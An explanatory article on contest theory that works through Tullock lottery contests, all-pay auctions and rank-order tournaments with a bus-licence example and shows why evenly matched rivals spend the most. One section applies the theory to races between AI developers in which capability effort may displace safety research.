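# Do Evenly Matched Rivals Try Hardest? Contest Theory and Safety in AI Development

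## What is a contest, and why would equal rivals try hardest?

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend money, work or other resources to win a prize and usually cannot recover what they spent, win or lose. Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger began the modern literature in the 1960s and 1970s with studies of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege, such as a monopoly, without producing anything. Economists have since applied the theory to lawsuits, wars, elections, promotions, sport and patent races. Its best-known result is that, in the standard models, contestants together spend most when they are equals and less as one of them pulls ahead. More recently, researchers have applied the theory to companies and states competing to build advanced AI, where the resources used to compete may be taken from work on safety.

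### Two bus companies and one licence

Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* distinguishes contests, in which people fight over who will own something, from ordinary markets, in which people trade things they already own. His definition of a contest has five parts: the contenders, the actions open to each, the prize, a function that turns everyone's actions into chances of winning, and the cost of each action.

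Suppose a town will grant a single licence to run buses to its airport, and two companies lobby for it. The licence is the prize, worth $100,000 to either company. Each company's effort is what it spends on lawyers, consultants and lunches with councillors. Economists use "effort" for anything a contestant spends to win, whether money or time.

The contest success function is the formula that turns the efforts of both companies into each one's probability of winning. In the simplest version, a company's chance equals its share of the total spending. If one company spends $20,000 and the other $10,000, the first has two chances in three. A company's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus its spending. With a $100,000 prize, the first company's expected payoff is about $66,700 minus $20,000, or $46,700.

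A council might pay less attention to the difference in spending than that, or more. Theorists express this by raising each side's effort to a power r before working out the shares:

chance of winning = (own effort)^r ÷ [(own effort)^r + (rival's effort)^r]

The exponent r, also written as m or alpha, is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. When r is 0, spending makes no difference and the two companies have even odds. A company that spends twice as much as its rival wins two times in three when r is 1, four times in five when r is 2, and about 97 times in a hundred when r is 5. As r grows without limit, the bigger spender's chance of winning approaches 100%.

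How much a company should spend depends on how much its rival spends. Its best response is the effort that gives it the highest expected payoff against a given effort by its rival. Corchón shows that when r is 1 and the prize is worth 1 to both sides, the best response is the square root of the rival's effort, minus the rival's effort. For the bus companies, this works out as follows.

| Rival spends | Best response | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
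| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4,000 | $16,000 | 80% | $64,000 |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| $64,000 | $16,000 | 20% | $4,000 |
| $100,000 | nothing | 0% | nothing |

A contestant's best response rises and then falls as its rival spends more. If the rival spends little, a modest sum is enough. If the rival spends more, it makes sense to spend more too, until the added chance of winning the licence is worth less than the extra spending it would take.

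When both companies spend $25,000, neither can do better by changing its own spending alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who proposed the idea in 1950. A company that raised its spending to $36,000 would increase its chance of winning to 59 per cent, but its expected payoff would fall from $25,000 to about $23,000. Cutting its spending to $16,000 would also reduce its expected payoff to about $23,000.

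### Why the underdog eases off

Now suppose one company has an advantage. It already runs the town's other routes and the councillors trust it, so each dollar it spends on lobbying counts as much as nine of its rival's. Contest theorists call this company the favourite and the newcomer the underdog. If each company still spends $25,000, the favourite wins nine times in ten.

Between equal companies, spending another $1,000 raises a company's chance of winning by almost one percentage point, which is worth about $980, nearly what it costs. For the underdog in the lopsided contest, another $1,000 adds about a third of a point, worth some $360. At the margin the underdog spends more than it gets back, so it cuts its spending. The favourite also gets back less than it spends at the margin, because its own extra $1,000 is worth only about $350, and it has even less reason to keep spending once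 the underdog cuts back. If the underdog drops to $10,000, the favourite can do the same, which lowers its chance of winning from about 96 to 90 per cent. It gives up less than $6,000 in expected winnings and saves $15,000.

Equal rivals cannot gain by cutting back in this way. If one of two equal companies cuts its spending from $25,000 to $16,000, it saves $9,000 but loses about $11,000 in expected winnings. The other company would not cut its own spending much, since its best response to $16,000 is $24,000.

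Equal rivals are said to try hardest because neither can safely ease off, whereas an underdog gains little from extra effort and eases off, which lets the favourite do the same. Economists commonly call this fall in effort the discouragement effect, according to *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, a survey of unequal contests by Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023). The stronger side may have an advantage because its effort counts for more, as with the bus company the councillors trust, because effort comes more easily to it, or because it values the prize more highly. The type of advantage matters because some kinds of inequality raise total effort under some conditions, and Chowdhury and colleagues consider it debatable whether inequality lowers total effort in general.

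Most of the literature uses one of three families of model. In a Tullock contest, named after Tullock's 1980 paper, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, or of total effort after each contestant's effort is raised to a power that measures decisiveness, as with the bus companies. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and every bidder, including the losers, pays its bid. A Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction when decisiveness is infinite. In a rank-order tournament, an employer or organiser fixes the prizes in advance and awards them by rank, and each contestant's output is its effort plus luck.

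The tournament model comes from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1979), which was published as a journal article in 1981. They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills cannot have tripled overnight. They argued that the president's salary works as a prize that draws effort from everyone still competing for the job. Less luck in their model has much the same effect as more decisiveness in Tullock's, because an extra unit of effort then improves a contestant's odds by more.

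### Who wants more effort?

Most contest theory takes the point of view of the designer, who sets the rules, and assumes that the designer wants as much total effort as possible. Mealem and Nitzan's *Discrimination in Contests* describes a town that invites bids for work on its sewers, roads, pavements and public gardens. Two companies compete for shares of the work, one with an established reputation and one little known, and the town can adjust the terms to give the weaker company a reason to compete harder. A sports league wants close matches because spectators will pay to watch them. An employer earns revenue from what its staff produce while competing for a promotion.

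The discouragement effect gives all of these designers a reason to make their contests more even. Golf clubs give strong players a handicap, and racing officials put extra weight on the favourite horse. But a contest can also induce too much effort. In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers try too hard when a firm sets too wide a gap between the winner's and the loser's pay, and a competing firm can lure them away with a narrower gap.

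The mathematics does not show that effort is good, though. Chowdhury and colleagues note that maximising it is a highly questionable aim when effort takes the form of corruption, harmful use of resources or waste. The bus companies together spend $50,000 on lobbying for a $100,000 licence, and the town gets no better bus service for it. By Corchón's formula, ten equal companies would together spend $90,000. He distinguishes contests by what the effort yields, so a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might well subsidise a contest in research and development.

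### From effort to accidents

At first, AI development looks like a contest that Corchón's planner would subsidise, because the effort produces research. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) uses an all-pay contest to study the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium, and the frontrunner's chance of victory rises with its advantage in capability. When technological uncertainty is low, the contest is highly decisive, and even the smallest advantage guarantees a win. A country that races gains speed over a rival that pauses, but reduces safety.

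That trade reverses the designer's preference. Capability effort here means what a developer spends on making its systems more powerful. If developers put in the most capability effort when they are evenly matched, and that effort comes at the expense of safety, then an AI regulator should worry about the conditions a sports league works to create, and the closest race could also be the least safe. The argument holds only if AI developers do try hardest when evenly matched, their capability effort displaces safety, and the displaced safety would have prevented the harm.

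The effect of equality on effort is easy to confuse with the effect of the number of rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when an industry splits into more firms, more of its resources go to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. That result compares, for example, two equal firms with five equal firms, and it leaves open whether two unequal firms would be safer than two equal ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses equality more directly. In the version of its model where every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team takes risks when the second team is close behind.

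Yet underdogs in an AI race may not ease off as the second bus company does. Economists have long studied patent races in which the laggard gets discouraged, but, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out, those models contain no disaster that could strike both firms, and a firm that fears one may choose its pace differently. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), lagging participants were more likely to choose unsafe development, which offered them a way to catch up. The participants were people playing a simplified game, not AI companies, so the result is at most a warning. But if lagging companies do behave this way, a wide gap could be dangerous too.

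Models of AI races often assume that effort spent on winning comes at the expense of safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, developers choose between the performance that wins the race and the safety that lowers the risk of disaster. Even under this assumption, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of the first paper, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough to pursue both.

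Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a third use for the same resources. An AI company can use its computing power for capability research, safety research or serving customers, so it can speed up capability research by taking computing power from customers instead of from safety research. In Gan's main model, the safety share stays fixed at 5 per cent of computing power, and only the split between capability research and customers changes.

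The race is still dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research. Gan models three companies through the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research, they finish in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three, chosen to serve their joint interest, they take 69 months and the probability is about 4 per cent. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company has more of it when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. Gan borrows the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so his results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025)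 makes the same argument without numbers, saying that racing shortens the time for safety research at each level of capability, so we should expect less progress on safety by the time developers reach the next level. Displacement can therefore happen even if no company cuts its safety budget.

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, to consider whether the safety work lost to a race would have prevented harm. A developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or released, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build or release safely. The developer is safe only while its safety range is above its frontier. On this picture, losing safety work matters a great deal if that work would have kept the range above the frontier. It matters little if the range was far above the frontier anyway, or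 too far below it for that work to close the gap.

The danger also depends on whose safety work is neglected. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winning team's system can cause a disaster, which we can call winner-only risk. A losing team can then neglect safety without hurting anyone, so the danger depends on how careful the winner is rather than on total effort, which peaks between equals. Gan assumes shared risk, where a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them stood to gain, so precautions matter even at a company that will never come first.

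## How does a Tullock contest produce the most effort between equals?

The fear that a close AI race will be careless starts from a claim about effort. The standard model behind that claim comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking*. As Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) describe his game in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, two players bid for a political favour, and the higher bidder is more likely to win but not certain to.

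Tullock wrote mostly about identical players. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, date the study of unequal players to the late 1980s. They distinguish a contestant's strength (how much its effort raises its chance of winning) from its motivation (how much it values the prize). A gap in either lowers total effort in the examples below, but the favourite behaves differently in the two cases.

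### Two equal rivals

Call the contestants 1 and 2. They value the prize at v1 and v2 and spend x1 and x2. In the simplest version, the lottery contest, decisiveness is 1 and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Contestant 1's expected payoff is then

v1 × x1 ÷ (x1 + x2) − x1

An extra dollar costs contestant 1 a dollar. It brings in v1 times the resulting rise in the chance of winning, and calculus gives that rise as x2 ÷ (x1 + x2)². Contestant 1 should go on spending while the extra dollar brings in more than a dollar, and stop where

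v1 × x2 ÷ (x1 + x2)² = 1

Economists call this the first-order condition. The left-hand side shrinks as x1 grows, so spending either more or less than this amount would leave contestant 1 worse off. (If the rival already spends v1 or more, even the first dollar brings in no more than it costs, and contestant 1 stays out.) Solving for x1 gives the best response:

x1 = √(v1 × x2) − x2

The table of best responses for the bus companies came from this formula, with v1 set at $100,000. Contestant 2 has the same condition with the labels swapped, v2 × x1 ÷ (x1 + x2)² = 1.

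In equilibrium both conditions hold at once. Both fractions equal 1 and have the same denominator, so their numerators must match: v1 × x2 = v2 × x1. Each side therefore spends in proportion to what the prize is worth to it, and contestant 1 wins with probability v1 ÷ (v1 + v2). Putting that back into either condition gives the two efforts and their sum:

x1 = v1² × v2 ÷ (v1 + v2)²

x2 = v1 × v2² ÷ (v1 + v2)²

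x1 + x2 = v1 × v2 ÷ (v1 + v2)

This is the only equilibrium. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) cites proofs of this for any number of contestants, whatever their valuations, costs and strengths.

In thousands of dollars, the airport licence is worth 100 to each bus company. The formulas then give the equilibrium in the earlier table, where each company spends 25, for a total of 50, and has an expected payoff of 25. If the town had drawn lots instead, each company's expected payoff would have been 50.

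### When one rival wants the prize more

Suppose the licence is worth 150 to one company, perhaps because the airport route would feed passengers into its other lines, and only 50 to the other. The favourite now spends 28.1 and the underdog 9.4, a total of 37.5. The favourite wins three times in four.

The efforts move apart because the favourite is competing for a bigger prize. If both companies spend 25, as before, an extra dollar raises the favourite's expected winnings by $1.50 and the underdog's by 50 cents. So the favourite spends more and the underdog spends less.

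The next table keeps the two valuations adding up to 200 and widens the gap between them.

| Value to favourite and underdog | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Total | Favourite's chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 100 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50% |
| 120 and 80 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 48.0 | 60% |
| 150 and 50 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 180 and 20 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 90% |

With the sum of the two valuations fixed at 200, total effort is their product divided by 200. It is largest when the valuations are equal, because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. A small gap, such as 120 against 80, reduces total effort only from 50 to 48, but a wide gap reduces it a great deal.

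The favourite's column does not quite fit the usual account of discouragement, in which both sides ease off. The favourite spends more than it would against an equal until the valuations reach about 162 against 38. At 150 against 50 it spends 3.1 more, and the total falls only because the underdog spends 15.6 less.

The favourite can also do better in the contest than if a coin toss decided who got the prize. When the favourite values the prize at 150 and the underdog values it at 50, the favourite's expected payoff is 84.4 from the contest and 75 from the coin toss. The underdog's is 3.1 from the contest and 25 from the coin toss. Corchón shows that the favourite does better in the contest whenever it values the prize more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as highly as its rival.

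This result depends on holding the sum of the valuations fixed. If the favourite's valuation rises from 150 to 200 while the underdog's stays at 50, the gap widens, but total effort rises from 37.5 to 40 because the sum has also risen.

### When one rival's effort counts for more

Now let both companies value the licence at 100 again, but let the councillors trust one of them so much that each dollar it spends counts as three. Its chance of winning is 3 × x1 ÷ (3 × x1 + x2). The first-order conditions become

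100 × 3 × x2 ÷ (3 × x1 + x2)² = 1 for the favourite

100 × 3 × x1 ÷ (3 × x1 + x2)² = 1 for the underdog

These two equations differ only in having x2 in one numerator and x1 in the other, so x1 and x2 must be equal. Writing x for both gives 300x ÷ 16x² = 1, so each company spends 18.75, for a total of 37.5. The favourite again wins three times in four.

A company whose money is three times as effective as its rival's still spends exactly what its rival spends, because only the ratio of the two efforts affects the odds. If either company raises its spending by 1 per cent, the odds shift by 1 per cent in its favour. At odds of three to one, that adds just under a fifth of a percentage point to either company's chance of winning. On a prize of 100, that gain is worth the same to both, so both stop at the level of spending where 1 per cent more would cost that much. Each dollar the favourite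 spends adds three times as much effective effort, but to a total that is already three times as large, so the proportional increase is the same.

The same reasoning gives a shortcut for every two-player contest in which only the ratio of efforts matters and each side's odds rise in proportion to its effort. If the favourite's chance of winning is p, then

effort = own valuation × p × (1 − p)

Each company spends p × (1 − p) times the value it places on the prize, where p is its chance of winning. This product is largest when p is one half, which is when an extra 1 per cent of effort changes the chance of winning most. Two equal companies that value the prize at 100 therefore spend 25 each. If the odds are three to one, the product falls to 0.1875. The companies then spend 18.75 each if both value the prize at 100, or 28.1 and 9.4 if they value it at 150 and 50. The total is 37.5 in both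 cases because the odds are the same and the valuations add up to 200.

The same calculation applies to the lopsided bus contest of the previous section, in which each of the favourite's dollars counted as nine. The favourite's chance of winning is 90 per cent, so each company spends 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the prize, or $9,000. Together they spend $18,000, compared with $50,000 when they were equals. The underdog expects to come out $1,000 ahead.

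According to Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, contests like this one and an essentially equivalent version of Lazear and Rosen's tournament are the only widely used ones that exactly fit the discouragement story, in which both sides reduce their effort as the gap between them widens. They call this a knife-edge case. Corchón proves more generally that in any two-player contest where multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, contestants with the same costs and valuation exert the same effort, however much the rules favour one of them.

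His result applies only to two players. Corchón considers three contenders who would win 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent of the time if they all spent the same. In equilibrium they win about 43, 43 and 14 per cent of the time, because the weakest spends less. With a prize of 100, his formulas give spending of 24.5 for each of the stronger two and 12.2 for the weakest. A third contestant may also spend nothing, which neither side does in a two-player lottery. If two companies each value a prize at $100,000, they spend $50,000 between them, so a newcomer's first dollar buys about one chance in 50,000 of winning. A newcomer that values the prize at $50,000 or less would get back no more than it spent, and does best to stay out.

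An advantage of one kind can also offset a disadvantage of the other. If the companies value the licence at 150 and 50, but each of the underdog's dollars counts as three, the odds are even. The favourite then spends 37.5 and the underdog 12.5, which brings the total back to 50. Total effort rises because the odds are closely matched, even though one company spends three times as much as the other. *Contest effort*, Mealem and Nitzan's survey of contest design, gives the corresponding rule for maximising effort, which is to weight the underdog's effort by exactly the ratio of the two valuations.

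### How each side answers the other

The best response rises and then falls as the rival spends more. It peaks at a quarter of v1, when the rival also spends a quarter of v1.

A contestant on the rising part of the curve does best by outspending its rival, which makes it the favourite, while one on the falling part does best by spending less and is the underdog. The favourite therefore spends more when the underdog does, but the underdog cuts back when the favourite spends more. Near the equilibrium, where the favourite spends $150 and the underdog $50, the favourite adds a dollar for each extra dollar the underdog spends. The underdog cuts its spending by about 33 cents for each extra dollar from the favourite.

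Suppose the companies in that contest both begin at 25 and take turns to adjust. The underdog drops to 10.4, and the favourite rises to 29.1. The underdog then drops to 9.1, and the favourite to 27.8. After a few more rounds, the favourite is at 28.1 and the underdog at 9.4. Equal rivals, by contrast, are both at the top of their best-response curves, where the slope is zero, so if one changes its spending a little, the other has almost no reason to change its own.

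Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, showed that both sides spend more when the underdog comes to value the prize more. When the favourite comes to value it more, the favourite spends more and the underdog less. If the favourite values the prize at 150, raising the underdog's valuation from 50 to 60 raises the favourite's effort from 28.1 to 30.6 and the underdog's from 9.4 to 12.2. Raising the favourite's valuation from 150 to 200 instead takes their efforts to 32 and 8. Each side's expected profit rises with its own valuation and falls with its rival's.

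The slopes also matter when one side can commit to an effort level before the other moves. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) found that a favourite who moves first exerts more effort than in the ordinary equilibrium, and an underdog who moves first exerts less. Suppose the prize is worth 150 to the favourite and 50 to the underdog. A favourite that moves first does best to exert 50, which is the prize's full value to the underdog, so the underdog stays out and the favourite's payoff rises from 84.4 to 100. An underdog that moves first exerts only 4.2, and the favourite reduces its effort to 20.8. Both are then better off than if they had moved at the same time, and total effort falls from 37.5 to 25.

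### Making the contest more decisive

The lottery contest fixes decisiveness, the exponent r, at 1. Tullock allowed other values. With any r, raising effort by 1 per cent shifts the odds by about r per cent, so the shortcut gains a factor:

effort = r × own valuation × p × (1 − p)

For equal rivals, p is one half and each spends r × v ÷ 4. With a prize of 100, that is 12.5 each when r is 0.5, 25 when r is 1 and 50 when r is 2. Each side's expected payoff is half the prize minus its effort, or v × (2 − r) ÷ 4. This payoff shrinks as r rises and reaches zero when r is 2, because the rivals together then spend the full prize.

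When r is above 2, the formula breaks down. At an r of 3 it would have each side spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, and so lose 25 on average, when it could lose nothing by spending nothing. Spending nothing is not stable either, because the other side could then win with a token bid, which is easy to beat. Tullock worried at length about contests in which the two sides seemed to spend more than the prize was worth. Baye and colleagues showed that this apparent excess came from using a first-order condition that no longer picks out the best choice.

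The pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each side settles on one definite amount, disappears when r is above 2. Baye and colleagues proved that an equilibrium in mixed strategies remains, at least when bids come in whole units of money. Each side then picks its bid at random, with odds the other side can't exploit, and together the two spend no more than the prize on average. This result fits a laboratory contest that Millner and Pratt ran in 1989 with an r of 3 and a prize of $8. The formula predicted that each player would spend $6, but the average was $3.34. With an r of 1, where the formula is valid, it predicted $2 and the average was $2.24.

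Textbook statements usually give the range for a pure-strategy equilibrium as r up to 2, and Mealem and Nitzan repeat it. That is exact for evenly matched rivals. Unequal ones run out of room sooner, because the underdog reaches a payoff of zero first. Nti established the necessary and sufficient condition for a unique pure-strategy equilibrium when valuations differ, and the underdog's payoff shows where the limit lies. That payoff is its valuation times (1 − p) × (1 − r × p), which stays positive only while r is below 1 ÷ p. A favourite with a higher valuation wins more often as r rises, so p itself depends on r, and the condition becomes

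r ≤ 1 + (v2 ÷ v1)^r

where v1 is the favourite's valuation. For equal rivals the right-hand side is 2. At 120 against 80 the limit is about 1.54, at 150 against 50 about 1.25, and at 180 against 20 about 1.09. It never falls to 1, so the lottery contest always has an equilibrium in definite amounts.

For example, when r is 2 and the valuations are 150 and 50, the formula gives spending of 27 for the favourite and 9 for the underdog. The underdog would then win one time in ten and collect 5 on average, for an expected loss of 4. It would do better to spend nothing, but then the favourite would have no reason to spend 27.

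## What changes when luck matters less or more?

In the lottery contest, a bus company that outspends its rival two to one still loses the licence one time in three. Suppose instead that the council gives the licence to whichever company spends more, even if only by a cent. This is the all-pay auction, in which decisiveness is infinite and luck plays no part. Economists use it to study lobbying, election campaigns, promotions and research races. A public-spirited politician might have a good reason to follow such a rule. *Caps on Political Lobbying* points out that a lobbyist who values the prize more spends more on average, so a politician who doesn't know how much each lobbyist values the prize can use spending as a clue.

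### Why neither side can settle on a bid

Suppose both companies value the licence at $100,000, and one plans to bid $40,000. The other does best to bid a cent more, which wins for certain and leaves it almost $60,000 ahead. The first company would then lose its $40,000, so it would rather bid a cent more still. They keep outbidding each other until the bids approach $100,000, where winning is worth almost nothing and the company that is behind does better to drop out. The other is then paying almost $100,000 for a licence it could have had for a cent, so it cuts its bid and the bidding starts rising again.

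A tie is also unstable, so no pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium. If both bid 40, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 10, but bidding a cent more would raise that payoff to almost 60.

If a company's rival can predict its bid, the rival can win by bidding slightly more, so each company has to bid at random. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out every equilibrium of this kind. With two equal companies there is only one, in which each picks a bid between 0 and 100 with every amount equally likely. Against such a rival, a bid of 30 wins 30 times in 100, so it brings in 30 on average, which is what it costs. Every other bid up to 100 also has an expected payoff of zero, so neither company can gain by choosing its bids differently.

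The companies' bids average 50 each and 100 in total, which is the full value of the licence and twice what the same two companies spend in a lottery contest. Half the time, the two bids add up to more than the licence is worth.

Adding equal bidders does not raise the total. When three companies value the licence at 100, each can bid 33.3 on average, again for a total of 100. Baye and colleagues found many other equilibria for three or more equal companies, including some in which a company sits out, but the expected total is the same in all of them. In the lottery contest, by contrast, a third equal company raises total spending from 50 to 66.7.

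### A stronger bidder and a weaker one

Now suppose the licence is worth 150 to the favourite and 50 to the underdog. The underdog will never bid more than 50, so the favourite can guarantee a win and a profit of about 100 by bidding a cent over 50. It will not make any bid with a lower expected profit.

This determines how often the underdog takes part. The favourite cannot always bid 50, because the underdog would then stay out and the favourite would be overpaying. So the favourite must sometimes bid very little, and a tiny bid is worth 100 to it only if that bid wins two times in three. The underdog must therefore stay out two times in three. In general, it stays out with probability 1 − v2 ÷ v1, where v1 is the favourite's valuation and v2 the underdog's. Otherwise it bids up to 50, with every amount equally likely.

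The favourite never stays out, and is also equally likely to bid any amount up to 50. An underdog who bids 30 therefore wins 30 times in 50, for expected winnings of 30 and an expected profit of zero. A favourite who bids 30 wins whenever the underdog stays out or bids less, which happens 13 times in 15, for expected winnings of 130 and an expected profit of 100. Baye and colleagues credit this equilibrium to Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989), which used unequal valuations to explain why so few groups lobby for a political prize and why they spend so little compared with its value.

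The favourite's average bid is half of v2, or 25. The underdog's is also 25 when it bids at all, but it bids only one time in three, so its average is 8.3. In general,

expected total effort = (v2 ÷ 2) × (1 + v2 ÷ v1)

which gives 100 for two equal companies and 33.3 for this pair. The next table uses the same valuations as the lottery table in the previous section.

| Value to favourite and underdog | Favourite's average bid | Underdog's average bid | Total, all-pay auction | Total, lottery contest |
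| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| 120 and 80 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 48.0 |
| 150 and 50 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 180 and 20 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 11.1 | 18.0 |

Equal companies spend twice as much in the all-pay auction as in the lottery, but very unequal companies spend less in the auction. Total spending is the same in both when the favourite values the licence about 2.4 times as highly as the underdog. A council that wants a lot of lobbying should therefore give the licence automatically to the higher spender only when the companies are fairly well matched.

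The all-pay total also falls much faster near the peak. Moving the valuations from 100 and 100 to 101 and 99 cuts it by about 2 per cent, whereas the lottery total falls by about 0.01 per cent.

The favourite also eases off at once in the all-pay auction. In the lottery contest, a favourite that values the licence at 150 against the underdog's 50 spends 28.1, slightly more than the 25 that each company spends when both value it at 100. In the all-pay auction the same favourite spends 25 on average, half of what each company spends when they are equal, because the underdog never bids more than 50. If the favourite's valuation rises from 150 to 200 and the underdog's stays at 50, the favourite's bids do not change. The underdog stays out three times in four instead of two in three, and total spending falls from 33.3 to 31.3. The same change raised total effort in the lottery contest.

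Being stronger has a similar effect to being more motivated. Suppose both companies value the licence at 100 but the council counts each of the favourite's dollars as three. The favourite needs only 33.3 to match the underdog's highest bid of 100, so it bids up to 33.3 and averages 16.7. The underdog stays out two times in three and also averages 16.7. As in the lottery contest, the two spend the same although one is three times as strong. Their total of 33.3 is the same as when they value the licence at 150 and 50.

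### Shutting out the strongest bidder

Because effort falls so steeply, the person who collects the bids has an odd incentive. Suppose three companies value the licence at 300, 100 and 90. The weakest never bids, because the favourite is equally likely to bid any amount up to 100. A bid of 30 would beat the favourite only 30% of the time, and a 30% chance of winning 90 is worth only 27. The other two behave as the formula predicts and together spend 66.7 on average, 50 of it from the favourite.

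If the council bars the favourite, the remaining companies are almost equal. The one that values the licence at 100 now bids anything up to 90 and averages 45. The other stays out one time in ten and averages 40.5. Their total is 85.5, so barring the favourite brings in 28 per cent more.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) derived this result, which economists call the exclusion principle, in *Rigging the lobbying process*. They showed that a politician who wants as much as possible from lobbyists, but cannot openly sell the prize, may do best to exclude the lobbyists who value it most.

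The politician gains from barring the favourite only if the favourite values the licence far more than the next two companies do, and those two value it about equally. If the third company valued the licence at 70 instead of 90, barring the favourite would lower the total from 66.7 to 59.5. If the favourite valued it at 120 instead of 300, the total with everyone admitted would be 91.7, and barring the favourite would again lower it.

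Excluding the favourite also gives the licence to a company that values it less. When the favourite can bid, it wins five times in six, and the licence is worth 266.7 to the winner on average, compared with 95.5 when the favourite is excluded.

Barring the favourite from a contest can raise total spending, but those barred might lose out. In an example that Baye and colleagues take from earlier work on regulation, several producers lobby to run a public utility as a monopoly, and a consumer organisation lobbies to keep its prices down to cost. A monopoly would cost consumers more than the producer would gain, because high prices also put people off buying. Suppose the monopoly is worth 100 to each producer and stopping it is worth 150 to the consumers. The consumer organisation is then the favourite, and it and one producer would spend a total of 83.3. If the regulator bars the consumer organisation,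 the producers compete as equals and spend a total of 100.

The principle depends on luck playing no part. In a lottery contest, the companies that value the licence at 300, 100 and 90 would all take part and spend a total of 81.8. Barring the strongest company would cut the total to 47.4, because that company alone spends 59.5.

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, argue that the case for barring the strongest bidder also depends on the rule that the highest bid must win. They propose a handicap under which the favourite wins only if it outbids every rival by a set margin. With valuations of 300 and 100, the politician can set the margin just under 200. The favourite then adds the margin to every bid and still wins five times in six, and the expected total rises from 66.7 to almost 266.7. Under the best rule of this kind, barring the strongest bidder never raises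 the expected total, although barring some of the others can.

### Taxing the winner

A council can also keep every company in the contest and change what the licence is worth to each. Mealem and Nitzan (2012), in *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction*, study a designer who taxes one company if it wins and subsidises the other if it wins, with the tax and subsidy balancing on average. In an all-pay auction, the designer gets the most effort by making the prize worth the same to both companies. If the licence is worth 150 to one company and 50 to the other, a tax of 50 on the favourite and a subsidy of 50 to the underdog raise total effort from 33.3 to 100.

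In the lottery contest, the best scheme narrows the gap but does not close it. For the same two companies, it leaves the licence worth about 117 to the favourite and 92 to the underdog. Total effort is then 51.5, compared with 50 if the council makes the two values equal.

In the lottery contest, the council does better to leave a small gap between the two valuations. The favourite then still wins more often than not, so the council collects the tax more often than it pays the subsidy. It can therefore afford a subsidy larger than the tax, which raises the sum of the valuations above 200. The small gap reduces effort very little, and the larger sum more than makes up for it. In the all-pay auction, even a small gap reduces effort by more than the larger sum increases it.

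### Effort plus luck

In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, luck instead affects how much each worker produces. The employer sees the output but cannot tell how much of it was due to luck.

Suppose two sales managers compete for a promotion that pays $100,000 more than the job the loser keeps. Each unit of effort adds one sale. The burden of effort grows with its square, so adding 10 sales is as hard on a manager as losing $5,000, and adding 20 is as hard as losing $20,000. Luck also affects their sales. The difference in their luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20 sales, so about two times in three their luck differs by less than 20 sales.

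One more sale matters only if the manager would otherwise have lost by less than a sale. How likely that is depends on the density of luck, which is the height of the bell curve at the point where luck would exactly cancel the difference between the two managers' expected sales. For managers with equal expected sales, that point is the top of the curve, and an extra sale raises the chance of winning by about two percentage points. On a $100,000 prize this is worth $2,000. Each manager goes on working until the next sale costs that much, which happens at about 20 sales. Lazear and Rosen put this in a single condition for each contestant:

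marginal cost of effort = prize gap × density of luck at the gap in expected output

The prize gap is the difference between the winner's pay and the loser's. Pay that both get regardless of the result affects only whether they enter the contest.

Suppose one manager has loyal clients who bring in 20 sales regardless of effort. An extra sale by either manager now changes the winner only if the underdog's luck is better by almost exactly 20 sales. That gap is one standard deviation, where the bell curve is 61 per cent as high as at its peak, so an extra sale is worth about $1,210 to either manager. Both cut their effort to 61 per cent of what it was, or 12.1 sales. With a head start of 40 sales, or two standard deviations, the curve is only 14 per cent as high as at its peak. Each manager's effort falls to 2.7 sales, and the favourite wins about 98 per cent of the time.

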